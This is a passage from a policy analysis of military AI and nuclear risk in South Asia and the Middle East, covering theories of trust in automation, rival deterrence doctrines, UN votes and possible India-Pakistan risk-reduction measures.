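In the *overconfidence* stage, users think the technology works better than it does, and they stop looking for its mistakes. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid. People with the aid, which was very reliable but not perfect, did worse. They missed events it didn't flag and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

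A *trust gap* may follow, in which people trust the technology too little because accidents and disappointments have lowered their opinion of it even as it improves. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. The equivalent in a nuclear command would be an officer ignoring software that has correctly identified an alarm as false.

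The last stage is *calibration*, when users have learned from experience what they can expect the technology to do. Horowitz expects calibration to be the safest stage and overconfidence the most dangerous.

The figures below are invented, but they show how the theory works. In each stage, a program gives officers 1,000 recommendations.

| Stage | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones that officers follow | Right ones that officers ignore |
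|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| Trust gap | 20 | 2 | 294 |
| Calibration | 20 | 4 | 49 |

Officers follow the fewest wrong recommendations during the trust gap. Horowitz acknowledges this and suggests that slight distrust of a good program might be a useful safeguard in missile warning. The harm depends on which advice officers ignore. Ignoring a recommendation to bomb a bridge leaves the bridge standing, but an officer who ignores advice to disregard a false alarm may help to start a war.

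Not every technology goes through these stages. Horowitz notes that people came to trust DVD players gradually as the players improved. An early accident can also make an armed force distrust a technology for years. Training can help officers reach calibration sooner, as can recruits who have used AI all their lives.

If AI improves slowly, armed forces will not think it ready for nuclear work, and if it improves fast enough, it may become reliable before they depend on it. Horowitz thinks the worst case lies in between, when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy systems with unfixed flaws. But fast progress would not help in every use, because it could make Pakistan's launchers easier to find as well as making warning software safer.

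Horowitz's theory works best for technologies, such as rifles, that change slowly enough for people to learn how they behave. Developers replace AI models often, and a new version may fail in different ways. An officer who spent two years learning when to distrust a program could become overconfident again after an update.

### States that fear for their arsenals

Horowitz also argues that states less sure they could launch a second strike will take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces, because they might otherwise be unable to retaliate at all. Pakistan is one of his examples.

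Pakistan's exposed capital and land-based launchers fit the theory better than its behaviour does. There is no public evidence that it has automated any part of its nuclear command. So far it has responded to its fears by building tunnels, more types of missile and a sea-based force. Khan notes that Pakistan has been among the more vocal supporters of legally binding limits on lethal autonomous weapons in international debates. This support does not refute Horowitz, since a poorer state has good reason to want limits on weapons that a richer rival can buy in larger numbers, and may still build its own if the campaign fails.

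According to the theory, India should be more cautious, at least where Pakistan is concerned, because its arsenal is becoming harder to destroy. India's confidence in its second strike could fall if Chinese surveillance improved quickly. But India may affect nuclear danger most through its conventional forces. If India uses AI to find targets faster, Pakistan could become less sure of its own second strike, and so more willing to take the risks that Horowitz describes.

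Israel should be the most cautious of the three, since no state in its region could destroy its nuclear weapons. Horowitz also groups Israel with the United States and Britain as democracies that regard well-trained people as the key to their military success. Because of Israel's nuclear opacity, outsiders cannot check whether it is cautious with AI in its nuclear forces. If the disputed accounts of hasty target checks in Gaza are right, a secure nuclear arsenal and a professional army do not guarantee that a state will use AI carefully outside its nuclear forces.

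Russia fits the theory poorly. It has one of the two largest arsenals in the world, including submarines and mobile launchers, yet its Soviet predecessor built Perimeter, and President Vladimir Putin has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional weakness relative to the United States, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This explanation is plausible, but it adds a second cause to the theory. A state may then take risks with AI either because it fears for its arsenal or because it expects to lose a war unless it uses nuclear weapons, and both reasons apply to Pakistan.

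Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state might also automate its nuclear weapons to make others give way, a motive that has little to do with fear for its arsenal. They count Pakistan's conduct in the Kargil war as an earlier attempt at nuclear blackmail. In their experiment, British members of Parliament were nine percentage points more willing to back down when the threat was automated, although on average they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suspect that greater uncertainty about the risk was enough to sway them. If so, even a state with a secure arsenal might gain from automating its weapons, or from pretending to have done so.

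Horowitz also expects autocrats to be tempted to use software in place of soldiers who might disobey an order. This argument fits Pakistan poorly. An insecure dictator may want to bypass the generals, but in Pakistan the generals control the weapons and would be reluctant to hand that control to software.

The word "dangerous" makes the theory hard to test. The United States, which has one of the world's most secure arsenals, has announced plans to use AI in Strategic Command's staff work. Horowitz can reply that this use is not dangerous because people will still control any launch. Unless scholars agree in advance on which uses count as dangerous, they can describe almost any cautious-looking state as evidence for the theory.

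### Different ideas of deterrence

Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, uses the example of Russia to dispute an assumption behind many arguments on both sides, that nuclear rivals mean roughly the same thing by deterrence. In English, to deter someone is mainly to threaten a response. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to holding someone back, and it can include acting first to limit what an opponent does. A Western program might therefore mistake a Russian move meant as a warning for the start of an attack, and the two governments could escalate unintentionally even if every machine worked as intended.

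India and Pakistan also have different ideas of what nuclear weapons are for, though Zatsepina does not discuss South Asia. India says it would use them only in retaliation. Pakistan also uses them to deter a conventional invasion, so it might move short-range missiles towards the border to warn India against a tank advance. Software built on India's assumptions might treat that movement as preparation to fire. Likewise, if India readied its missiles to protect its ability to retaliate, Pakistani software designed by people who distrust India's no-first-use pledge could report preparations for a first strike.

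Two warning programs can calculate very different chances of attack from the same evidence if their designers chose different starting estimates. Suppose both programs detect launchers leaving their garrison, and both are designed on the assumption that this is four times as likely when an attack is coming as when it is not. A program with a starting estimate of 5 per cent would raise it to 17 per cent, while one with a starting estimate of 40 per cent would raise it to 73 per cent.

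People misread foreign doctrines long before they had AI, but Zatsepina argues that AI makes the problem worse because it is fast and opaque, and because its advice can look more objective than a person's. The starting figure in the example is a political judgement, but a minister who saw only "73 per cent" might take it for a measurement. Developers could reduce the problem by running the same data under both countries' assumptions and showing both results. This would be difficult with Israel, which has published no nuclear doctrine.

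Zatsepina also considers how AI could help leaders understand an opponent or check compliance with arms-control agreements, but argues that such uses need transparent software, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which rivals rarely have. Some uses do not need all of these conditions. For example, India could use AI to tell whether a radar signal is a flock of birds without Pakistan's trust or cooperation.

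### Where regional authors place the danger

Several Pakistani authors attribute most of the danger to India's programme. *South Asia's AI Arms Race*, from the Islamabad think tank CISS, says that both countries, but particularly India, are bringing AI into their armed forces, and links the technology to increasingly offensive Indian doctrines. Another CISS article calls Pakistan's approach "reactive" and cites Indian press reports of about 140 AI-based surveillance systems along the India-Pakistan border. Mirza (2025), in the journal of the Islamabad Policy Research Institute, draws on reports about India's swarm drones and AI spending.

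This emphasis is partly fair, because India has the larger programme and the stronger conventional forces. But being reactive would not make Pakistan's programme safer. A Pakistani air-defence system could still mistake an airliner for a missile.

The pattern has exceptions. Another CISS article raises concerns about the use of AI in both countries' doctrines. *Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Topychkanov, 2020), a SIPRI collection on South Asia, includes a chapter on AI in Pakistan's own nuclear command. Nazir and Imtiaz, both with academic backgrounds in Islamabad, call the risks of AI structural in their article for the Irregular Warfare Center and trace them to factors such as disinformation and opaque advice.

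The Indian work discussed here shows less sign of a matching concern about Pakistan's AI, though it comes from only a few authors. Sethi writes about nuclear states in general and does not assess India's or Pakistan's programme. Joshi mostly compares India with China and the United States, and worries that India is behind. Sushant Singh criticises India's own commanders most sharply. Indian authors may find Pakistan's AI less frightening than China's because Pakistan could not use it to disarm India.

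Theorists write much less about the Middle East. Horowitz discusses Israel mainly as an example of a democracy, and Zatsepina concentrates on the great powers, as do Winter-Levy and Lalwani. Researchers who focus on the region tend to study other questions. Bin Nasser studies how governments see military AI, TRENDS studies the exposure of the Gulf states, and Feldstein (2026), writing on what some commentators call the "first AI war", asks how far anyone could protect civilians in Iran. There may be more research in Hebrew, Persian or Arabic. But the usual theories apply only where there are two nuclear-armed rivals and some published doctrine, and the region has neither.

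### What the disagreements are about

Governments would settle some of these disputes by opening their files, but not those about how people behave when frightened or how soon a change will come.

| Question | Type of disagreement | Competing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Could India find nearly all of Pakistan's launchers? | Fact | Outsiders cannot check; most estimates doubt it |
| Did India attack a nuclear-related site with AI-guided weapons in 2025? | Fact | The Arms Control Association says so; public evidence is much weaker |
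| What matters more in a crisis, the attacker's doubts or the defender's fears? | Theory | The attacker's (Winter-Levy and Lalwani); the defender's (Sethi) |
| Will armed forces keep AI away from dangerous nuclear tasks? | Theory | Usually, if their arsenals are secure (Horowitz); spillover is unavoidable (Bracken) |
| Can defenders adapt as fast as AI improves? | Time horizon | It depends on the two speeds (Winter-Levy and Lalwani) |

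The Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear-weapons infrastructure, and says that India "launched such an attack" on Pakistan in 2025. The nearest known cases are the strikes on air bases and the possible hit in the Kirana Hills, and there is no public evidence that AI selected a nuclear target. This error could distort the wider argument by leading readers to think that states have already used such weapons against nuclear infrastructure, when as far as outsiders know they have not.

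In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Yale political scientist Paul Bracken expects the world to become "intrinsically more dangerous" over the next 15 years, whatever policies the United States or others adopt. He argues that new technologies are changing war while nuclear weapons return to the centre of world politics and power shifts between states. AI will unavoidably spread into nuclear forces, he argues, and it can already help to track and destroy mobile targets that used to escape.

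To show how software can recognise a vehicle's habits from many small clues, Bracken describes the phone apps that American car insurers offer their customers. The apps record speed, braking and routes, from which the insurer can work out whether a parent or a teenager is driving. But drivers install the app to get a discount, whereas a launcher crew can leave its phones behind and vary its route. Bracken also observes that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find an answer. India might therefore gain a temporary ability to disarm Pakistan, but a permanent one is unlikely.

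In 2024, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered both benefits and risks. They did not reverse that view in June 2026, but they reported that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence, planning, operations and office work. They also saw modest progress in the November 2024 agreement between China and the United States that humans must control nuclear weapons, a step they had recommended. If they are right about the Pentagon's priorities, the near-term danger comes mainly from conventional forces, as Khan and SIPRI also argue, though Bracken could still be right about 2041.

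*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, which Horowitz directs, says that how fast armed forces can absorb AI matters more than how fast AI improves. It forecasts that the capabilities in question will remain in flux "for years rather than months". Maven partly supports this, since the Pentagon started it in 2017, nine years before the large campaign in Iran. But once the system was working, the Pentagon could add a new language model to it much faster. Nuclear commands will probably adopt AI more slowly than that, but the conventional forces they fear may adopt it at least as fast.

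Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, there will be periods when an arsenal is unusually exposed. The danger is greater when the threatened state can't see the improvement. Pakistan can watch India launch 52 satellites and has years to dig more tunnels in response. If India wrote better software to analyse the images it already collects, Pakistan might not find out, and its generals would have to decide whether to prepare for a threat they couldn't confirm.

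## Which rules and agreements could reduce the danger?

India and Pakistan can photograph each other's tunnels and airfields but cannot inspect each other's software, so each would have to take many promises about AI on trust. No outsider can check the most widely supported promise, that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### What the governments have promised

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. An earlier committee vote was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

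No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore, gives some of their reasons. The United States, Britain and France said the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the text omitted dangers beyond nuclear command and did not account for differences in what states disclose about their command systems.

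India also abstained, but its 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, kept human judgement at the centre of nuclear decisions, according to *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026). Israel voted against the resolution. Publishing a policy on controlling nuclear weapons would be difficult for Israel because it does not admit having any. The United Nations' list of the nine opponents does not include Iran, which has no nuclear weapons for such a policy to cover.

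Governments have also discussed military AI at three summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each produced a non-binding document. About 60 governments endorsed the Seoul document, but only 35 of the 85 at A Coruña endorsed the latest one. It is unclear whether Pakistan was among the 35.

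| State | AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Autonomous weapons, November 2025 | REAIM documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Abstained | For | Not known to have endorsed any |
| Pakistan | Abstained | For | Endorsed the 2024 document |
| Israel | Against | Against | Attended in 2023 without signing |
| Iran | Did not vote against | Abstained | Not known to have endorsed any |
| United States | Against | Against | Endorsed in 2023 and 2024, declined in 2026 |

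A United Nations committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the UN record. India had voted against the first such resolution in 2023. It supported this one as a whole but abstained on one operative paragraph.

Separate talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013, while India has said a binding treaty would be premature. Iran is not a member. In September 2026 the negotiators agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

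At UN talks in November, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, but Israel, Russia and the United States opposed them (The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). The participating countries settled for working on a possible accord until 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Brazil's ambassador said diplomats are "very slow" (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

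Even a strict ban on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Gospel, Maven or the Indian army's targeting tools, because a person approves each strike. Diplomats discussed such systems in Geneva in June 2026, at the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that ideas ranged from banning AI in targeting to exchanging information voluntarily. The United States did not attend, and the participants agreed on little beyond the need for further talks.

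### What a promise of human control leaves out

States broadly agree that people should control nuclear decisions, but *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that they have not said which actions this covers. In its narrowest form, a promise of human control covers only the launch order. A prime minister who approved a program's recommendation after 30 seconds would keep that promise, and so would an officer who lost contact with the capital and fired on authority granted in advance.

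A wider promise could also cover warning. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" presumably includes judging whether an alarm is real. But the wording leaves open how much checking that person must do, and automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's output with little scrutiny.

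Even this wider promise does not cover surveillance or conventional targeting. A program that searches satellite pictures for Pakistani launchers may belong to India's army or intelligence services and have no connection to India's nuclear command. In the earlier example where an Indian missile destroys a nuclear-armed Babur launcher, a person makes every decision about nuclear weapons. Both governments could keep their promises and still end up in a nuclear crisis. Pakistan's complaint about resolution 80/23 is therefore a good one, even if Pakistan also had other reasons to abstain.

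The promise still has some value, because it would make automated retaliation harder to use as a threat. A government that has publicly promised human control could not advertise a "dead hand" without admitting that it had broken its word. States with no plans to build such a system, probably including India and possibly Pakistan, would also give up little by making the promise.

### What India and Pakistan have already agreed

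Despite their hostility, India and Pakistan have experience of working together to reduce nuclear risks. They have exchanged lists of nuclear facilities every January since 1992, including in 2026, less than eight months after they bombed each other's territory.

| Arrangement | What it provides | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline between the heads of military operations, set up after the 1971 war | Calls between the armies, usually weekly | Any duty to call after an accident |
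| Hotline between the foreign secretaries, agreed in 2004 | A line for reducing nuclear risks | The same |
| Agreement on nuclear facilities, signed in 1988 | A ban on attacking them, and yearly lists | Missile garrisons; any check that the lists are complete |
| Airspace agreement, 1991 | Combat aircraft stay 10 kilometres from the border | Missiles; any mention of drones |
| Agreement on ballistic missile tests, 2005 | At least three days' notice | Cruise missiles and drones |
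| Agreement on nuclear-weapon accidents, 2007 | Immediate notice of an accident that could spread radiation or risk nuclear war | Ordinary accidents with conventional missiles |

India and Pakistan wrote most of their agreements for the weapons that worried them at the time. In May 2025 they attacked each other mainly with drones and cruise missiles, which the agreements on airspace and missile tests do not cover. The 1988 agreement protects reactors and fuel plants, but governments generally do not read it as protecting missile bases or command posts. Each side also decides which facilities to list under it.

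Adding cruise missiles to the 2005 agreement would be the simplest fix. It would stop one side from mistaking a test for an attack, and each side's radars could often detect a test the other had not announced. India might refuse because it also builds cruise missiles with China in mind and would not want to give Pakistan its test schedule. But both countries already warn airlines to avoid test areas, so India would lose little additional secrecy.

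### The BrahMos accident of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead, and nobody died. India did not use the military hotline to warn Pakistan. Pakistan's army announced the incident the next evening, and India admitted it only on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

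An Indian inquiry later found that officers had not followed procedure, and the government dismissed three of them. In a court case, the air force said the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India refused.

None of the existing agreements clearly required India to call, because the missile was not ballistic, the launch was not a test, and the accident did not involve a nuclear weapon. A call would have come too late to help anyone on the ground, since the missile spent less than four minutes over Pakistan. But India could have used it to tell Pakistan's commanders what they most needed to know, that no more missiles were coming. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return, but held back because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong.

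Pakistan's restraint owed a lot to timing. There was no crisis that week, and a single missile without a warhead was an unlikely way to start a war. If the same missile had crossed the border on the night of 9 May 2025, Pakistan's officers would have had little reason to think it was an accident.

The hotlines have worked better when both sides wanted to talk, as when the heads of military operations arranged the ceasefire of May 2025. A rule that either side must call within, say, ten minutes of losing control of any missile or armed drone would have addressed the failure to use the hotline in 2022. Pakistan could tell whether India had followed the rule, since it would know when a missile arrived and when India called.

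### Five narrower measures

Su and colleagues recommend goals that governments can reach soon. Five possible measures address specific ways AI or drones could turn a small clash into a nuclear crisis.

India and Pakistan could set up a channel for drone incidents. If an Indian surveillance drone lost its radio link and drifted towards a Pakistani base, an Indian officer could phone Pakistan to give the drone's type, its last position and whether it was armed. This could prevent Pakistan from treating a fault as an attack. Pakistan could check the call against its radar tracks and the wreckage, but a caller could still describe a real attack as an accident. The channel would also need a way to sort serious cases from minor ones, because India's border force recovered nearly 300 drones along the Punjab frontier in 2024, many of them used to smuggle drugs.

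The United States and the Soviet Union set a useful precedent in 1972, when they agreed on how their navies should behave around each other and began meeting every year to review incidents. India and Pakistan promised in 1999 to negotiate their own agreement on incidents at sea but never concluded one. Either country might refuse a channel for explaining drone flights, because using it means admitting ownership. Pakistan could not have phoned to explain its drones in May 2025 while publicly denying that it had sent any. India might also fear that Pakistan would claim that drones carrying weapons to militants had merely strayed.

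One rule would let an air-defence network shoot down small drones automatically but require a second officer to confirm any other target, such as a crewed aircraft, using a separate source of information. In February 2019, during the air clash with Pakistan, an Indian battery shot down an Indian helicopter near Srinagar, killing six airmen and a civilian. In January 2020, an Iranian crew expecting an American attack shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. People made both mistakes without AI, but an automated network could repeat such an error at several batteries at once.

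The delay for an extra check is easier to accept for aircraft than for missiles, because in 20 seconds an airliner travels about 5 kilometres and a BrahMos about 18. Pakistan could not verify that India had such a rule, because India could change a software setting in seconds. But India would benefit from the rule even if Pakistan did nothing in return. India's air force might still object that Pakistan could exploit the delay by making missiles look like aircraft on radar.

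A promise not to break into nuclear command networks could prevent a government from concluding, during a war, that an enemy was disabling its ability to retaliate. The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan already forbids any action aimed at damaging a nuclear facility. The two governments could state that this includes cyberattacks and extend the agreement to nuclear communications.

This measure would be the hardest of the five to verify. Software planted to read messages can often delete them too, so the victim cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. The intruder might also be a third country. In 2019 malware reached the administrative network of India's Kudankulam nuclear power station, and researchers linked it to North Korean hackers, not to Pakistan. A government might refuse the promise because spying can reassure it that the enemy is not preparing to fire.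 It would also have to reveal which networks carry nuclear orders so that the other side could avoid them. If conventional forces share those networks, the government would be asking for protection for those forces' communications as well.

A rule could bar targeting software from recommending any site that nobody has examined in the past year. This might prevent strikes on buildings that have changed use, which is one reported explanation for the strike on the school at Minab. Suppose a database holds 10,000 sites and 1 per cent of them change use each year. After five years without checks, about 490 entries would be wrong. If an analyst could review 20 sites a day, checking the whole list once a year would take 500 working days, or a year's work for two or three people.

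An enemy could not verify these checks but would have no reason to object to them. The attacker's own government could check the dates in the software's records. Armed forces might resist because the rule would remove targets from the list just when commanders wanted more, and because the dated records would later show who had relied on old information. A new photograph may show a playground beside a former barracks, but the checks would still miss changes hidden from view, such as a nuclear warhead inside an ordinary depot.

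Software can measure how much new data differs from its training data. When the difference is large, a warning system could withhold its estimate and prompt officers to check the sensors themselves. This might have helped in 1983, when sunlight on clouds set off a false alarm in the Soviet warning system.

But real attacks can look odd too. Suppose the software flags 90 per cent of false alarms for checking, but also 20 per cent of real attacks. It would then delay one genuine warning in five. India could probably accept that delay because of its no-first-use pledge, but a government that planned to launch on warning could not. Such a government would also worry that an enemy might feed in strange data to slow the system down. Neither country could verify the other's settings, so each would have to adopt the measure for its own safety.

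Only the drone channel and the cyber promise would require negotiation between India and Pakistan. They are probably the least likely to happen soon, because India resists rules that seem to fit only its rivalry with Pakistan. In November 2026, India and Israel cast the only votes against a UN draft on regional conventional arms control. Pakistan had introduced the draft with Belarus, and 180 states supported it (The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026)). India cited cross-border security concerns. It also has to consider China, which would not be bound by limits India agreed with Pakistan.

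### Why the Middle East has fewer options

Israel and Iran have no hotline or embassies in each other's countries, and they do not exchange lists of nuclear sites. Iran does not recognise Israel, and urgent messages have to pass through other governments. An agreement like the one India and Pakistan signed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites would require Israel to give up its policy of bombing such sites in hostile states. If the agreement worked both ways, Israel would also have to list its own sites, which would be hard to reconcile with its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. A promise not to hack nuclear command networks would raise the same difficulty.

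Israel has used military hotlines when they served its interests. From 2015 it had one with Russia to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. In September 2018 Syrian air defences, responding to an Israeli raid, shot down a Russian aircraft and killed 15 people. Russia complained that Israel had given it only a minute's warning, while Israel blamed Syria. A hotline between Israel and Iran would have the same problem, because an attacker that relies on surprise will not give early warning.

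Israel, Iran and the United States could each still check old target data and require a second confirmation in air defence without talking to one another. The United States has the strongest reason to start by checking its target data, because of Minab and the pace of its bombing.

The most ambitious proposal for the Middle East is a zone free of nuclear weapons, which Iran and Egypt first put to the UN General Assembly in 1974. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed a wider version that would also ban chemical and biological weapons, as part of the deal that extended the treaty indefinitely. A UN conference on the wider zone has met most years since 2019, but Israel and the United States have not attended.

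The General Assembly supported a nuclear-weapon-free zone again in 2025, by 173 votes to 3 with 3 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. Israel and the United States had requested the committee vote on the text. The large majority has little practical effect because the zone would be meaningless unless Israel joined.

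Israel says that peace and recognition by its neighbours must come first, while Arab states and Iran want Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without waiting for a general peace. The wars since June 2025 have made both positions harder to change. A zone would also depend on inspectors, and Iran is still keeping them out of its bombed sites.
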